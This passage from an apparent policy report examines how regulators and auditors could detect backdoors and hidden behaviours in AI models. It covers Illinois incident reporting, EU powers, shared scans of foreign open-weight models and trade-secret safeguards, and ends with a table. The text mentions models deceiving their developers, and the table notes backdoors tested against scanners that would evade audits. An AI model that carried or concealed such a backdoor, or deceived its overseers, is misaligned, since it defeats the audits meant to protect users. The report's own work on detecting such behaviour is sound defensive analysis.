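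When it takes effect in January 2027, the Illinois law will require developers to report some incidents within 72 hours, but its definitions leave out many that involve hidden behaviours. Unauthorised modification of the weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but that does not cover a model that secretly does what its developer wants. The reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the first anonymised summary is due by January 2029.

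### When the developer is abroad

Auditors can scan a foreign developer's open-weight model without permission. But an American auditor can't force a Chinese developer to share its training logs or let auditors interview its engineers.

The laws above help less than their wording suggests. A large foreign developer that makes a model available in Illinois could fall under the Illinois law, but the attorney general might struggle to collect a penalty, let alone get an auditor into the building. The EU's rules apply to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The Commission can order a model's withdrawal, but it can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

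Brundage and colleagues designed their fourth level partly for cases like this, so that the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with basic safety standards. Such verification would require an agreement between the two governments and technology that doesn't exist yet.

In the meantime, a government body could examine the most widely used foreign models once, on everyone's behalf. If a thorough examination cost $500,000 and 1,000 companies used the model, it would cost $500 per company. The body could publish its findings with the model's hash, so users could check that they had the same file. It would have to examine popular fine-tuned copies separately. NIST's center, which already evaluates Chinese models, could add scans for backdoors.

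A clean result would still be weak evidence if the developer was suspected of planting the hidden behaviour. The examiners could keep some of their methods secret from the developer, but users would then have to take more of the findings on trust.

Regulators can also audit the domestic companies that host or adapt foreign models, since their staff, premises and logs are within reach. An auditor could check that the hosted file matches the one the government examined, and inspect any data the company used for fine-tuning. These checks would cover tampering after the model's release, but not the original training.

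### Secrets, leaks and false assurance

Developers worry that auditors will expose trade secrets. During the drafting of the EU AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and the evidence on backdoors is against it.

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to protect a developer's secrets during an audit. An auditor can run analyses on the developer's computers without copying the weights, after testing them on a mock version of the model. For unrestricted access, the auditor can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and professional rules could also help, as they already do when financial auditors handle sensitive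 information. None of these protections is perfect. For example, some measurements of a model's internal activity would let an auditor reconstruct part of the weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

Giving auditors wider access also increases the number of people who could change a model and put a backdoor in it, a risk that matters more here than a leaked secret. Developers can largely prevent this by giving auditors a separate copy to train and experiment on, and by comparing the hash of the release version before and after the audit.

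An audit may also make people careless. A bank that hears a model has "passed an independent audit" might give it access to payments, even if the auditor read only the developer's safety plan. Trout and colleagues encourage insurers to use audit reports to speed up underwriting, so the same mistake could affect premiums. The best protection is a report that specifies what access the auditor had. Illinois requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, so a careful reader should be able to tell whether anyone examined the weights, unless the developer redacts that part. Brundage and colleagues also propose that findings lapse automatically when the model or another key assumption changes.

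### The options side by side

| Option | What the auditor could see | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit by invitation, first level | Outputs from several versions and some documents | Triggers that are easy to guess or that misfire | Secret triggers, and anything the developer conceals |
| Embedded evaluators with full access | Weights, training data, intermediate versions and staff | Many simple backdoors, and suspicious changes between versions | Well-disguised poison and triggers that defeat scanners |
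| Licensed verifiers | Whatever the law and the standard require | Only what the standard covers | Secret triggers, if the standard doesn't require scans and records |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The safety plan, internal controls and related records | Failure to protect weights as promised | Poisoned data, and backdoors that managers ordered |
| European Commission evaluations | Documents, and the model through an API or deeper access | Simple backdoors, if its experts get the weights | Behaviours that nobody yet suspects |
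| Government red teams | Test copies of models and training systems | Weak defences, and how often auditors catch planted backdoors | Whether a particular release has a backdoor |
| Incident database | Reports from many users | Harmful behaviour that recurs with one model | Behaviour that nobody has triggered, noticed or reported |
| Shared scans of foreign open-weight models | Weights, but no training records or staff | Many simple backdoors, including some that a third party added | Backdoors that the developer tested against the same scanners |
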